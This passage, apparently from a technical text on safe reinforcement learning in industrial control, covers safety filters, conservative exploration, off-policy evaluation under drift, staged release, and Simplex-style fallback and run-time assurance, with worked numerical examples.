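A filter that blocks unfamiliar actions also keeps the learner from collecting data that could show they are safe. In the one-line plant, a filter designed for b = 1 might block gains above 2. When the actuator wears to b = 0.2, the best gain is 5, but the filter limits the learner to a gain of 2, which removes only 40% of the error per step. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) notes that a search with a badly chosen starting set and a cautious exploration setting may never leave that set.

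A safety filter can also undermine change detection by restricting exploration. The guarantees for *DARLING*, the learner that probes for changes at intervals, hold only if changes are far enough apart and certain states are reachable. If a filter blocks access to those states, the guarantees may no longer apply.

In Zhang and Zheng's work, a stronger response to surprise slowed recovery after changes. After 300 iterations, the half-cheetah's reward was about 12,900 with a penalty scale of 0.5 and 7,100 with a scale of 2. However, each setting was run only once, and removing the response gave an even lower reward of about 5,800.

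A filter hinders learning less when safe actions also provide information about the blocked ones. In the one-line plant, every safe input does this because it provides information about b. Suppose random disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the controller adds pushes of 0.1, which are tiny compared with the limit of 10. After four pushes, or about 20 minutes at five-minute steps, the standard error of the estimate of b is 0.25, small enough to detect a repair that raises b from 0.2 to 1. The learner could then calculate the effect of gains it had never tried.

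A Gaussian process that treats distant settings as unrelated can't use data from one to predict whether another is safe, so the controller has to expand its safe set in small steps. Building the plant's structure into the model therefore makes exploration safer and faster, as long as the assumed structure is correct.

The software should also record the action the filter applied with each result, rather than the action the learner proposed. Suppose the learner proposes −40 at an error of 8 and the filter changes it to −17, which moves the repaired plant to −9. If the software stores the proposal with that result, the learner calculates b = 17/40, or about 0.43, and chooses a gain of 2.35, which is unstable. Logging both actions helps with monitoring, since a rise in the number of interventions may be an early sign that the plant or the policy has changed.

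The objection is strongest when a fault appears only near a limit. A chiller that has lost a tenth of its maximum capacity may behave normally at half load, so small exploratory changes there won't reveal the loss. Loosening the filter would let the learner discover it, but possibly on the hottest day of the year, when full capacity is most needed. A planned full-load test in mild weather, with staff present and the baseline controller ready, would provide the same information at much lower risk.

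## How is a new policy tested before it replaces the current one?

A safety filter checks one action at a time, so a policy can pass every check and still waste energy all winter. Before switching to a new policy, operators need to know how it will perform over days or weeks compared with the current one. They can estimate this from records of past operation, or run the new policy while limiting the damage it can do.

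### An allowance for experiments

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, proposed a rule that limits the cost. At every moment, the learner's total reward so far must be at least 1 − α times what the baseline controller would have earned:

Σ r_learner ≥ (1 − α)·Σ r_baseline

They studied bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among a few options and its choices don't affect what happens later. Their algorithm picks the most promising option and calculates the lowest plausible total reward if it tries that option. If this total would still satisfy the rule, the algorithm tries the option. Otherwise it uses the baseline.

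Suppose the baseline earns a reward of 100 a day and α is 0.05, so the rule requires an average of at least 95. Each day on the baseline adds 5 to the learner's budget. After nineteen days the budget is 95, so the learner could earn nothing on the twentieth day and still average 95.

Now suppose wear reduces the baseline's true yield to 80, but the rule still uses 100. If the budget is calculated from measured rewards, each day on the baseline now reduces it by 15. A budget of 95 runs out within a week, and running the baseline longer cannot rebuild it. The rule then forbids exploration when the learner needs data about the worn plant. It even rejects a candidate known to yield 90 and keeps running the baseline, which yields 80.

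If the software instead credits every baseline day with the assumed 100, it keeps exploring but overstates what the plant has earned. After nineteen baseline days and one day at zero, it records a total of 1,900, when the plant has earned 1,520. The actual total is still 95% of what the baseline would have earned on the worn plant, but an operator who relied on an average of 95 a day has received an average of 76.

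An outdated figure is more dangerous when it is too low. If engineers change it to 80 and a repair then restores the baseline to 100, the rule lets the learner earn as little as 76 a day indefinitely, a loss of 24% instead of the permitted 5%.

Wu and colleagues also have a version that estimates the baseline's average from its rewards, but it assumes that the true average is constant. If the baseline earns 100 a day for 100 days and then 80 a day for 20 days, the estimate is still 96.7. While the learner is in control, the baseline produces no new rewards, so the estimate isn't corrected.

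*Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) shows that uncertainty about the baseline can also make the rule needlessly strict. Suppose a candidate must earn at least 95% of what the baseline earns, the baseline earns between 80 and 100, and the candidate is an exact copy of it. Comparing the candidate's worst case with 95% of the baseline's best case gives 80 − 95 = −15, so the copy appears to use up budget. In fact, both earn the same amount, so the copy adds 5% of that amount to the budget, which is at least 4.

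Cheng's remedy is to bound the difference between the new policy and the baseline directly. In simulations that began with 20 observations of varied actions, this cut the share of rounds spent on the baseline from 88.2% to 19.4%. Re-evaluating past decisions with newer data cut it to 0.5%. When all 20 observations came from the baseline, as they would in many plants, the share was 94.1% without the direct bound, 91.8% with it, and 12.1% with re-evaluation. The method assumes a fixed relationship between actions and rewards, and Cheng notes that the experiments do not establish robustness to drift.

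### When actions have lasting effects

An experiment can leave a plant in a worse state for the baseline policy. If a learner drains a hot-water tank overnight, the baseline starts the morning with a cold tank and collects less reward than usual. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that returning to the baseline may therefore not rebuild the budget immediately. Their algorithm pessimistically estimates the total reward from all the policies it has run plus the one it proposes to run next, allowing for the state in which each policy starts.

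In a test on a simulated stockroom with space for six items, the baseline earned an average of 0.565 per step and the best policy 0.603. The algorithm never violated the rule, while the same learner without the rule often did during the first 15,000 steps. But each step represents a month, so those steps cover 1,250 years. The method also assumes that the stockroom never changes and that the baseline's average performance is known.

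A minimum on total reward still allows a very bad episode if the learner has already built up enough surplus. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, instead set a minimum expected reward for each episode. Their learner meets it by mixing the new policy's action probabilities with the baseline's. Suppose an episode has a single decision, for which the baseline earns 100 and the new policy might earn only 40. With a minimum of 90, the learner may follow the new policy with a probability of up to one-sixth. Because the minimum applies to the expected reward, one episode in six could still earn 40.

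### Estimating a policy's value from old records

Off-policy evaluation estimates what a candidate would earn using records of a different policy, so the candidate doesn't have to run. The usual method, importance weighting, uses the same ratios of action probabilities as Canonaco and colleagues' test for changes in the plant. For example, suppose a controller sets a valve once a day:

| Valve | Current policy | Candidate | Weight | Reward |
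|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half open | 80% | 20% | 0.25 | 50 |
| Fully open | 20% | 80% | 4 | 60 |

In 100 typical days, the current policy leaves the valve half open on 80 and opens it fully on 20, earning an average of 52. The estimate for the candidate is

(80 × 0.25 × 50 + 20 × 4 × 60) / 100 = 58

which is correct.

Importance weighting can evaluate a candidate policy only if the current policy sometimes takes the actions that the candidate prefers. The hotel's old controller, a proportional-integral loop, always gives the same command in the same situation, so its records contain no evidence about other commands and can't be used to evaluate the learner this way.

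Long sequences also make the weights extremely uneven, because each weight is a product of many ratios. Suppose the current policy chooses between two actions with equal probability every five minutes, and the candidate chooses them with probabilities of 55% and 45%. If each day is treated as one sequence of 288 actions, 100 days of records from the current policy provide about as much information as six days of running the candidate.

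### Releasing a policy only if a lower bound passes

An estimate of 58 could be luck. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, require stronger evidence, using a lower confidence bound of the kind they had introduced in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015). Their procedure is to

1. set aside a fifth of the records for finding a candidate and keep the rest for testing,
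2. search the first set for a policy that seems likely to do well and pass the test,
3. calculate a lower bound on that policy's value from the test set,
4. release the policy only if the bound is at least as high as a chosen threshold, such as the current policy's performance.

Separate test data are necessary because a search through thousands of policies will find some that look good by chance.

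One of their bounds uses Student's t-test:

lower bound = mean − t·s/√n

where s is the standard deviation of the weighted rewards, n is the number of test records and t depends on the confidence level. In the valve example, the mean is 58 and s is about 91. With 100 test days and 95% confidence, the lower bound is about 43, so the candidate fails against a threshold of 52 even though it is better. The bound would reach 52 only after more than 600 days. Comparing the average reward at each valve setting would need far less data here, but it wouldn't work for long sequences, which rarely repeat.

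The confidence level applies to a single test. Thomas (2017) notes in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* that over k tests, each with an error probability of δ, the chance of at least one error is guaranteed only to be no more than kδ. With nightly tests at δ = 0.05, this limit reaches 100% after 20 nights. Keeping it at 5% for a year requires δ = 0.00014, and therefore much more data for each release.

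*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (Hu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of test to a driving policy. A candidate replaces the current policy only if the lower bound on its estimated performance is at least the current policy's estimated performance, and a rule-based policy takes over whenever it appears better than the learned one. The system's return was 44.7% higher than ordinary PPO's when another vehicle cut in and 108.2% higher in emergency braking. These figures compare the whole system with PPO and don't measure how often a new policy was worse than the one it replaced, which the test is meant to prevent.

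*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) measured the rate of false approvals more directly and found that a similar test kept it at or below 5% over more than 2,000 repetitions with synthetic data. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) uses off-policy estimates to enforce the conservative rule while the learner explores.

### Why old records mislead

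Importance weights correct for the difference between two policies, but not for changes in the plant since the data was recorded. Suppose a fault has reduced the reward for a fully open valve from 60 to 45. The candidate would now earn 46 and the current policy 49, but the candidate's estimated reward from the old records is still 58. Adding more old records would narrow the confidence interval around 58 until the candidate wrongly passes the test.

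Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are only approximate if conditions change. In *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments*, Liu, Chandak and colleagues (2023) say that existing estimators that reuse old data are too biased to give a valid confidence interval. They propose an estimator that uses a regression model to correct this bias as the amount of data grows.

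A performance guarantee can also account for a change in conditions. In *InvEvolve* (2026), a method for choosing inventory policies, the bound on lost performance has a separate term for the shift between the replayed data and actual use, but the operator still has to find out how large that shift is.

### Forecasting a policy's performance

*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) tests a forecast of the candidate policy's performance instead of its past average. Suppose the candidate's estimated value over the last four months was 70, 66, 62 and 58, while the current policy's stayed at 60. The candidate has the higher average, 64, but if these trends continue, its value next month will be 54, below the current policy's 60.

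Their method, SPIN, works as follows:

1. Use importance weighting to estimate what the candidate would have earned in each past episode.
2. Fit a smooth curve to these estimates and extend it to a future episode.
3. Randomly flip the signs of the differences between the estimates and the curve, add them back to the curve and fit it again. Repeat this many times to find out how far the forecast could be wrong.
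4. Do the same for the current safe policy.
5. Release the candidate only if the lower bound on its forecast is higher than the upper bound on the safe policy's. Otherwise, keep the safe policy and collect more data.

Step 3 is called the *wild bootstrap*. It suits these data because it allows some estimates to be much noisier than others, which happens when several policies produced the records.

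Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommendation system whose user's interests changed with the seasons. They aimed for a failure rate of at most 5%, where a failure means running a policy that is worse than the safe one. The table shows the measured rates, averaged over many settings of each algorithm:

| Speed of change | SPIN | Test that assumes no change | Forecast with no test |
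|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 19.8% | 37.6% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 15.3% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 6.6% | 11.9% | 38.6% |

The test that assumes conditions don't change did worst when they changed slowly. Faster change made its estimates noisier, so fewer new policies passed and the safe policy stayed in place more often. Ignoring slow wear may therefore be harmful.

When conditions stayed the same, SPIN's extra caution reduced its improvement over the safe policy to 0.62, compared with 0.85 for the ordinary test. When conditions changed at speed 1, SPIN's improvement was 0.28 and the ordinary test's was only 0.12.

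In a second experiment, the learner adjusted insulin doses for a simulated diabetes patient whose sensitivity to insulin changed over time. The two methods improved treatment by similar amounts, but only SPIN kept failures near the 5% target. This was a harder test because performance in the simulator didn't always follow the kind of curve that SPIN assumes.

### The smoothness assumption and later methods

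SPIN assumes that each policy's performance changes smoothly over time. Assuming only that the plant's dynamics change slowly would not be enough. Chandak and colleagues show that if transition probabilities change by at most ε per episode, and rewards stay the same, a policy's performance can still change by as much as

γ·R·ε / (1 − γ)²

per episode, where R is the largest possible reward or penalty per step. With the hotel agent's γ of 0.98 and ε = 0.001, this is 2.45R. Total discounted reward can only range from −50R to 50R, so after about 40 episodes the bound allows any value at all.

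Fouling or battery wear may produce a smooth enough trend, but replacing an actuator or upgrading a sensor causes a jump, which Chandak and colleagues exclude. After a repair, engineers would have to discard the old trend and wait for new data.

SPIN also assumes that the controller's actions don't cause the change. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that gets a daily reward of 8 for walking or 10 for running. Running wears out its motors, which reduces future rewards for both. A method that treats the wear as externally caused will choose running every day, because running earns more on any given day. If each day of running cuts later rewards by 1%, a robot that always walks will have earned more in total after 48 days than one that always runs.

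OPEN estimates how performance would have changed if the candidate policy had been in control in the past. This matters when, for example, running wears out a robot's motors. Records from a robot that ran would show its walking getting steadily worse, but a robot that only walked would have kept its motors in good condition. OPEN assumes that past behaviour always affects performance in the same way, rather than that performance follows a smooth trend. Fitting a new type of motor would violate OPEN's assumption.

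Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, doubt that a curve fitted to past periods can predict the future well. They give weight to records from times that resemble the target date, such as the same season or day of the week, and use a regression model for the remaining differences. To evaluate a heating policy for January, this method would use records from earlier Januaries. It handles recurring weather well but not equipment wear, because the heat exchanger was cleaner last January.

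### Running without control, then with a little

Engineers usually combine statistical tests with a staged release. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends tests on held-out scenarios, then stress tests in a simulator and replay in a digital twin, a model matched to the particular plant. Shadow mode and a limited release come next. The new policy takes over fully only after engineers have tested the monitoring and the procedure for restoring the old version.

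A simulator can safely reproduce a pump failure or a record heat wave, but only if someone has modelled it correctly. In shadow mode, the new policy receives the real plant's live data but does not control the plant. This can reveal missing sensor readings, software crashes and commands outside the permitted range. It also shows where the new policy disagrees with the current one, but not how the plant would respond to the new policy's commands.

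A shadow test can miss an unsafe policy, as the one-line plant shows. Suppose a candidate with a gain of 2.5 runs in shadow beside the baseline, which has a gain of 0.3. If the candidate were in control, its first input would move the error from 8 to −12, beyond the safety limit. In shadow, the baseline reduces the error from 8 to 5.6 and then 3.9, so the candidate recommends inputs of −20, −14 and −9.8, which shrink with the error and look like stronger versions of the right correction.

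*Stepping Out of the Shadows* (2024) describes an agent that trains in shadow mode and then takes over only in states where it estimates its action is worth more than the baseline's. The method worked on a simple task of reaching a target while avoiding an obstacle. The handover depends on the agent's value estimates, which may be least reliable for actions the baseline never tried.

A limited release gives the candidate control of a few units or a few hours, so operators can see how the plant responds to it. If rewards can't be negative and the units don't affect each other, running the candidate on 5 of the hotels' 104 air-handling units can reduce the total reward by at most about 5%. This satisfies Wu and colleagues' rule with α = 0.05 without first saving up reward for nineteen days, but any loss falls entirely on the guests served by those five units.

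Small trials can easily miss rare failures. If five units run for 30 days without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2% per unit per day, at 95% confidence. That calculation assumes that results are independent across units and days, which is not true of five units in the same weather. A trial in April is also weak evidence of how the policy will perform in August, and 30 days may be too short for extra valve movements to cause visible wear. Shared equipment can also distort the comparison, because a new policy that draws more chilled water may do well on its own units by leaving less for the units running the current policy.

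### How often, and how far, to update

Waiting longer between releases gives the learner time to improve by more than the noise in its training. Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, calculate the probability that a new version is worse than the one it replaces as approximately

Φ(−μ·√h / σ)

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, h is the time since the last release, μ is the average improvement per unit of time and σ measures how much it varies. If μ is 1 per week and σ is 3, a weekly release has a 37% chance of making things worse. After 25 weeks, the chance is 5%.

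Zhou and colleagues use such probabilities to plan a release schedule in advance that limits the expected number of bad updates. They mention that US regulators let makers of AI-based medical devices specify planned changes beforehand. Their model assumes that the population the policy serves doesn't change. In a plant that wears, waiting 25 weeks also leaves an increasingly outdated policy in control.

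Designers can also limit how far each update moves the policy. Hu and colleagues use PPO's *clipping*, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction in one update. If that fraction is 20%, an action's probability could still rise from 1% to 95% in 25 updates, and the hotel learner makes up to 10,000 updates a night. A deployment limit should therefore cap the distance from the last approved policy. Thomas and colleagues similarly search for candidates among mixtures of a new policy and the initial one.

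Such limits keep the candidate close to behaviour that the records cover, which makes its estimated value more reliable. They don't show whether the change is an improvement, and even a small change can be dangerous. In the one-line plant with b = 1, raising the gain from 1.9 to 2.1, or about 10%, makes a stable loop unstable.

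## When and how should control return to an earlier or simpler controller?

A policy that passes every test before release can still fail in service if the plant later changes. Operators can then use *fallback*, which hands control to the baseline controller, or *rollback*, which restores an earlier saved version of the learned policy. Fallback can take effect within one control step. Rollback takes longer because someone has to choose a version, and the right choice depends on what went wrong.

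### Where fallback and rollback fail

The one-line plant is unstable when the absolute value of its error multiplier, 1 − bk, exceeds 1. The table gives the multiplier for a learner that has adapted to a worn actuator, a copy of that learner saved on its first day, and the baseline controller.

| Actuator | Learner, k = 5 | First-day copy, k = 1 | Baseline, k = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn, b = 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.94 |
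| Repaired, b = 1 | −4 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Stronger replacement, b = 2.2 | −10 | −1.2 | 0.34 |
| Far too strong, b = 7 | −34 | −6 | −1.1 |

After an ordinary repair, fallback and rollback both work, but rollback works better. If the technician fits an actuator with b = 2.2, however, the first-day copy is unstable too, and an error of 1 passes the safety limit of 10 after 13 steps. The baseline still removes two-thirds of the error at every step. At b = 7 even the baseline fails, and operators would have to stop the actuator or run the plant by hand until someone found a gain below about 0.29.

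A baseline can also fail because it is too weak. Suppose the actuator is worn and a steady load pushes the error up by 1 at each step. The learner holds the error at 1. If a false alarm returns control to the baseline, the error climbs toward 16.7 and crosses the limit after 14 steps. The multiplier of 0.94 does not reflect this risk because it describes a plant without a load.

In the hotel system, rolling back to yesterday's weights would achieve little if the learner trained on the same bad records that night. Engineers have to stop the updates, then either restore the old version's replay buffer or remove the bad records. They also need to know the conditions in which each saved version worked.

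Rollback to the best saved version is the natural remedy when the plant hasn't changed and the updates alone caused the damage, as with the simulated ant that collapsed even though friction stayed constant. Operators can still fall back to the baseline at once, which gives them time to find that version.

### The Simplex architecture

Most fallback designs descend from the *Simplex architecture*, in which a complicated controller that nobody can fully verify normally runs the plant. A simple, verified baseline controller stands by, and a decision module switches to it before the plant leaves the set of states from which the baseline can recover. Crenshaw (2008) describes this as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues, and the phrase "using simplicity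 to control complexity" to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting example. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow program sorts correctly but can't prove it for a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, with a verified routine that prevents it from adding, deleting or altering items. They then check in a single pass that the result is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow one sorts the list, so the output is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

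Control is harder, because there may be no way to check whether a command is correct. Sha's solution checks only whether the plant would still be within its stability margin after the command. If the command might lead to instability, the module rejects it. Otherwise the module accepts the complicated controller's command, even though it may not be correct.

For the one-line plant, the decision module can use a simple test. If the learner proposes an input u, the module calculates x + b·u and hands control to the baseline if the result is beyond 10 in either direction. With b = 1, the baseline shrinks every error, so every error up to 10 is recoverable. A learner with k = 5 quadruples the error at each step, so the switch must act once |x| exceeds 2.5. Starting from an error of 0.1, the sizes of the errors are:

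| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No switch | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 25.6 | 102 | 410 |
| With the switch | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.2 |

The learner is allowed to raise the error from 1.6 to 6.4 because the baseline can still recover from 6.4. At step 3, the module blocks the learner's next command and the baseline takes over. A safety filter would have replaced only that command and left the learner in control.

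The module needs b and up-to-date measurements, but not the learner's gain. If its readings arrive one step late, the learner can act twice before the baseline takes over, so the threshold has to fall from 2.5 to 10/16, or about 0.6. With the old threshold, the module would first react to the reading of 6.4, when the error had already reached 25.6.

Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilize. This rules out conditions that the normal controller could handle but the secondary one couldn't.

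Sha also requires engineers to verify that faults in the complicated software cannot corrupt the baseline, that the baseline always runs on time, and that it works correctly despite those faults. Timing is harder to guarantee if a learner trains on the same computer as the baseline, because a large training job could use up the memory or processor time that the baseline needs in an emergency.

### Finding the recoverable set

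A plant can still be within its limits when it is too late for any controller to keep it there. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) give the example, in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash. A vehicle that travels at speed v and can brake at a rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so the recoverable states are those with at least that much room ahead.

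Few plants have such a simple formula. Engineers can calculate a region in advance, but Hobbs and colleagues note that this becomes intractable for complex systems with many variables, and that the calculated region may be much smaller than the true one. Engineers can instead simulate the baseline while the plant is running. The module checks that the simulated plant stays within its limits for a fixed time and ends in a small set of states already known to be safe, such as a vehicle at rest. After a change in the plant, engineers only have to update the simulator's parameters. But the further ahead the module simulates, the more measurement noise and model errors can affect the result.

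As with the robot cart, worn brakes can shrink the recoverable set without anyone noticing. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) simulated a small rover with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second and brakes that slow it by 1.6 metres per second every second, so it needs 0.2 metres to stop from full speed. With another 0.2 metres for clearance and a centimetre for blind spots between its sensors, the module must hand over control when an obstacle is 0.41 metres away. If the brakes lost half their strength, the rover would need 0.4 metres to stop, and a module that still used the 0.41-metre threshold would let it stop about a centimetre from the obstacle.

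Recovery may also take too long, even from a recoverable state. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, criticize existing backup controller designs for setting no real-time deadline for correcting the plant's course. In the one-line plant, the baseline takes six steps to bring an error of 6.4 below 1. If each step lasts five minutes, recovery takes half an hour, which may be too long for a chemical reactor even if the error never reaches 10.

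### Run-time assurance in aircraft

Aviation engineers call this approach *run-time assurance*. In the clearest success that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the unverified controller was a human. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

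The international standards organization ASTM sets out the architecture for uncrewed aircraft in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021). The standard calls the unverified controller the complex function and the baseline the recovery function. A safety monitor selects which one controls the aircraft, and an input manager checks the data that the monitor and the recovery function receive.

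The designer sets two boundaries. When the aircraft crosses the inner one, the trigger threshold, the monitor selects a recovery function. If the aircraft also crosses the outer one, the whole system has failed. In the one-line example with k = 5 and b = 1, the inner boundary is 2.5 and the outer one is 10. The recovery function may bring the aircraft back inside the threshold so the complex function can resume control, or it may hold the aircraft safely between the two boundaries for the rest of the flight.

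The guarantee applies only where both a working monitor and a working recovery function exist. ASTM expresses this coverage as

D = (D_R1 ∪ D_R2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …)

where each D_R is the set of conditions that one recovery function can handle and each D_M is the set in which one monitor can detect trouble. Suppose a building's baseline controller can cope with outdoor temperatures from 5 to 30 °C, and its monitor is reliable from 10 to 40 °C. The coverage is 10 to 30 °C. Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the standard, say that designers must fill any gaps with new monitors or recovery functions, or forbid operation there. That could rule out the learner in a heat wave, when the building might benefit from it most.

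The monitor, the switch and the recovery function must meet the level of assurance that the complex function's task calls for, but the complex function itself doesn't have to. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers therefore don't have to repeat the safety verification whenever the complex function changes. This is a strong argument for using the architecture with a policy that changes every night, because no certification process could be repeated that often.

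The argument is weaker when the plant changes too. Engineers verify the monitor and the recovery function using a model of the plant, and wear or a repair can make that model wrong. They would then have to verify both components again, even if the policy had stayed the same. Like a safety filter, run-time assurance doesn't ensure good performance, and ASTM advises designers not to use it as a substitute for good design of the complex function.

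### Retraining while the baseline is in charge

The original Simplex designs disabled the complicated controller after a fallback until someone turned it back on. Phan and colleagues wanted the system to correct a neural-network policy and then return control automatically. Their version works as follows:

1. If the network proposes an action that would leave the recoverable set, the baseline takes over.
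2. At each step after that, the network proposes an action in shadow mode, and a model of the plant simulates its result.
3. The learner trains on these simulated results, with a large penalty for any action that would leave the recoverable set.
4. Control returns to the network when the plant passes a separate test.

A learner behind a filter needs a penalty to learn that its own proposal was unacceptable, as well as a record of the action that the filter applied. In an experiment with a simulated pendulum, Phan and colleagues trained some policies only on acceptable actions by replacing each bad proposal with the baseline's action. Without the filter, all these policies proposed an unrecoverable action in every one of 1,000 test runs. Policies that had been penalized for their bad proposals never did.

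The rover had to reach a target in a field of 12 obstacles. In 10,000 runs, the system fell back 456 times, and the baseline was in control for 70,974 steps in all, or an average of about 16 seconds per fallback run. To see what the retraining had achieved, the experimenters then tested versions of the network without the switch, using the same 1,000 starting points:

| Result in 1,000 runs | Before retraining | 20,000 updates | 50,000 updates | 71,000 updates |
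|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed an unrecoverable action | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

These updates helped more than three million further steps of ordinary training did, probably because they concentrated on situations where the policy had gone wrong. But progress was uneven, and after 20,000 updates more runs were timing out and the average return was slightly lower than before retraining. The rover returned control to the network based only on its distance from obstacles, so the network could resume before it had improved.

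Phan and colleagues also tested an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to a simulated diabetes patient. They deliberately used a poorly trained network. The baseline controller could only switch off the insulin pump, because no controller can remove insulin already given. Of the first 400 runs, 250 triggered a fallback to the baseline, and none of the remaining 9,600 did. The average return after retraining was 2.9 times the original.

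That baseline protects the patient from dangerously low blood sugar but lets the sugar level rise, so it is safe only for a while. Similarly, if a chiller's fallback is to shut down, the equipment is safe but the building gets warmer.

All these tests used one simulator as both the plant and the model for retraining. When the model is wrong, retraining in shadow can reinforce the mistake. For example, the outdated model that misled the safety filter in the one-line plant would give the learner the highest possible reward for an input that actually moves the error from 8 to −32.

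*Off-policy retraining* avoids this by using the baseline's actions and the plant's actual responses. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) prefers it to shadow-mode retraining because it doesn't require a simulation or a model. In the one-line plant, the baseline's first input at an error of 8 would be −2.4, which would move the error by 2.4 and reveal that b = 1. However, the records contain no data on actions that the baseline would never take, and the pendulum experiment shows the risk of training only on acceptable actions. The 2022 method reduces this risk by starting with the replay buffer from the original training and gradually replacing its contents with new records.

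### Handing over without a jolt

ASTM requires designers to ensure that switching doesn't cause harmful transients. A proportional-integral baseline can easily cause one. Suppose the learner has a cooling valve 40% open and the room is 1 °C too warm. The baseline's command is 10 percentage points of opening per degree of error, plus a term that accumulates past errors. While the learner was in control, this term kept growing because the baseline kept adding up errors that its commands couldn't affect. If the term has reached 80 percentage points, the valve will jump from 40% to 90% open at handover.

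The software can prevent the jump by resetting the accumulated term to 40 − 10 = 30 at the handover, which makes the baseline's first command 40%, the valve's current position. Similarly, if a learned policy has a memory, that memory should contain what happened while the baseline was in control, not a gap or the commands the policy would have given.

The software can also blend the two controllers' commands, which Hobbs and colleagues mention as a way to avoid abrupt interventions near the edge of the safe region. Blending can be dangerous when the learner is causing the trouble. In the repaired one-line plant, an equal mixture of the learner's k = 5 and the baseline's k = 0.3 has a gain of 2.65, which is unstable. If the software phased the learner out in five equal stages, starting from an error of 2, the error would reach 6.1 and then 13. A gradual transfer is better suited to giving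 control back to a policy that has passed its tests.

### When to hand control back

If the learner regains control as soon as the plant is back inside the trigger threshold, the system may switch back and forth indefinitely. In the one-line example, the baseline reduces the error from 6.4 to 2.2, just below the threshold of 2.5. The learner takes over, still with k = 5, and the error jumps to 8.8. The baseline reduces it to 2.1, the learner raises it to 8.4, and so on. Hobbs and colleagues note that this switching, called *chatter*, can wear out actuators and disrupt other components.

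The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, a stricter threshold for giving control back than for taking it away. At full speed, the rover's network loses control when an obstacle is less than 0.41 metres away and gets it back only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The rover takes five steps at top speed to cover the extra 0.4 metres, so the network can't trigger another fallback for at least four steps.

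Hysteresis alone doesn't fix a bad policy. With a return threshold of 0.5, the one-line plant's baseline would bring the error down to 0.37. Once back in control, the learner would raise it to 1.5 and then 5.9, and the baseline would have to take over again. Phan and colleagues used a better test for the pendulum and the pancreas. Before returning control, the module simulates the plant under the learned policy for several steps and checks that no fallback would occur. The one-line plant's policy would fail, and the baseline would stay in control until someone retrained or replaced the policy. This test again depends on a correct value of b.

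Frequent switching can be unstable even when both controllers are stable. Take a plant with two errors, x and y, such as the temperature errors of two connected rooms. At each step, controller A changes them to 2y and 0, while controller B changes them to 0 and 2x. Starting from errors of 1 and 1:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
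| B only | 1, 1 | 0, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A, B, A, B | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 0, 4 | 8, 0 | 0, 16 |

Either controller alone would remove both errors in two steps. But its first step passes a doubled error to the other room, and alternating switches controllers before the second step can remove it, so the error keeps doubling. This can't happen in the one-line plant, where the product of two stable multipliers is always smaller than 1, but it can happen in most real plants, which have more than one state variable.

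A minimum time between switches, or *dwell time*, prevents this. Suppose that either controller, running alone for n steps, leaves an error of at most C·ρⁿ times its starting size. Here C is at least 1 and allows for temporary growth, and ρ is less than 1. If each controller stays in charge for at least τ steps, the errors die away provided that C·ρ^τ is below 1, or

τ > ln C / ln(1/ρ)

For C = 2 and ρ = 0.9, the minimum is seven steps, or 35 minutes for a controller that acts every five minutes.

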